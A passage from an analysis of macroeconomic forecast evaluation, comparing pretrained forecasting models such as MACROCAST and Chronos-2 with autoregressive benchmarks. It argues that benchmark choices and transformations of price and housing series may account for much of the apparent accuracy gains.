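Employment again stands out because every model beat the autoregression at one month, which supports the conclusion that other series help, at least over short horizons. The gains were small for the typical series. MACROCAST's median RMSE ratio was 0.971 at one month and 0.995 at twelve, while the Bayesian VAR's rose from 0.991 to 1.029. Since MACROCAST did about as well as Chronos-2 without access to any future data, leaked outcomes are unlikely to explain all of the pretrained models' success.

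These ratios aren't comparable with those of Bańbura and colleagues, who forecast the level of employment a year ahead and so added up twelve months of growth. Carriero and colleagues transformed most series, including employment, into monthly changes or growth rates, so their twelve-month employment forecast was for growth in a single month a year away, which is much harder to predict.

Price series show how this choice can create small gains. The database's standard transformation turns a price index into the change in monthly inflation. If monthly inflation is a slow-moving level plus a lot of noise, an unusual movement in one month reverses in the next, and later changes are almost unpredictable. A one-lag autoregression still forecasts small movements for those later months.

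Stock and Watson cite a 1970s estimate of about 0.11 for the smoothing parameter of monthly inflation. With that value, and allowing for the one-month delay in the data, forecasting no further change in inflation would give an RMSE 0.97 times the autoregression's at one month and 0.998 times at three. MACROCAST's median ratios for prices were 0.962 and about 0.998, so most of its gain could have come from a flaw in the benchmark.

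Housing is the only group whose gains grew with the horizon, with Chronos-2's median RMSE ratio falling from 0.88 at one month to 0.76 at twelve. The benchmark may again be part of the reason, because noise makes a series look less persistent than it is. Suppose noise accounts for a tenth of the variance of housing starts, and their underlying level keeps 98% of its gap from average each month. An autoregression with one lag would then have a coefficient of about 0.88, which implies that only 22% of today's gap remains after a year. The correct figure is 71%. In this example, even the no-change forecast is 11% more accurate than the autoregression at twelve months, though it is 3% less accurate at one month.

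MACROCAST's gains also varied a lot over time. They were largest around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, while the autoregression was hard to beat in the mid-2000s and from 2016 to 2019. For the federal funds rate, most of MACROCAST's advantage came from the rate cuts of 2008–09, and it was less accurate than the autoregression when the Federal Reserve raised rates in 2022 and 2023.

Carriero and colleagues describe the autoregression as similar to a random walk, but the difference matters in that last episode. The autoregression forecasts changes in the rate, so it could project part of each month's rise into the next. A no-change forecast of the rate would have been too low month after month as the rate went from near zero to above 5%. A model that was less accurate than the autoregression in 2022 could therefore still have beaten the no-change forecast easily.
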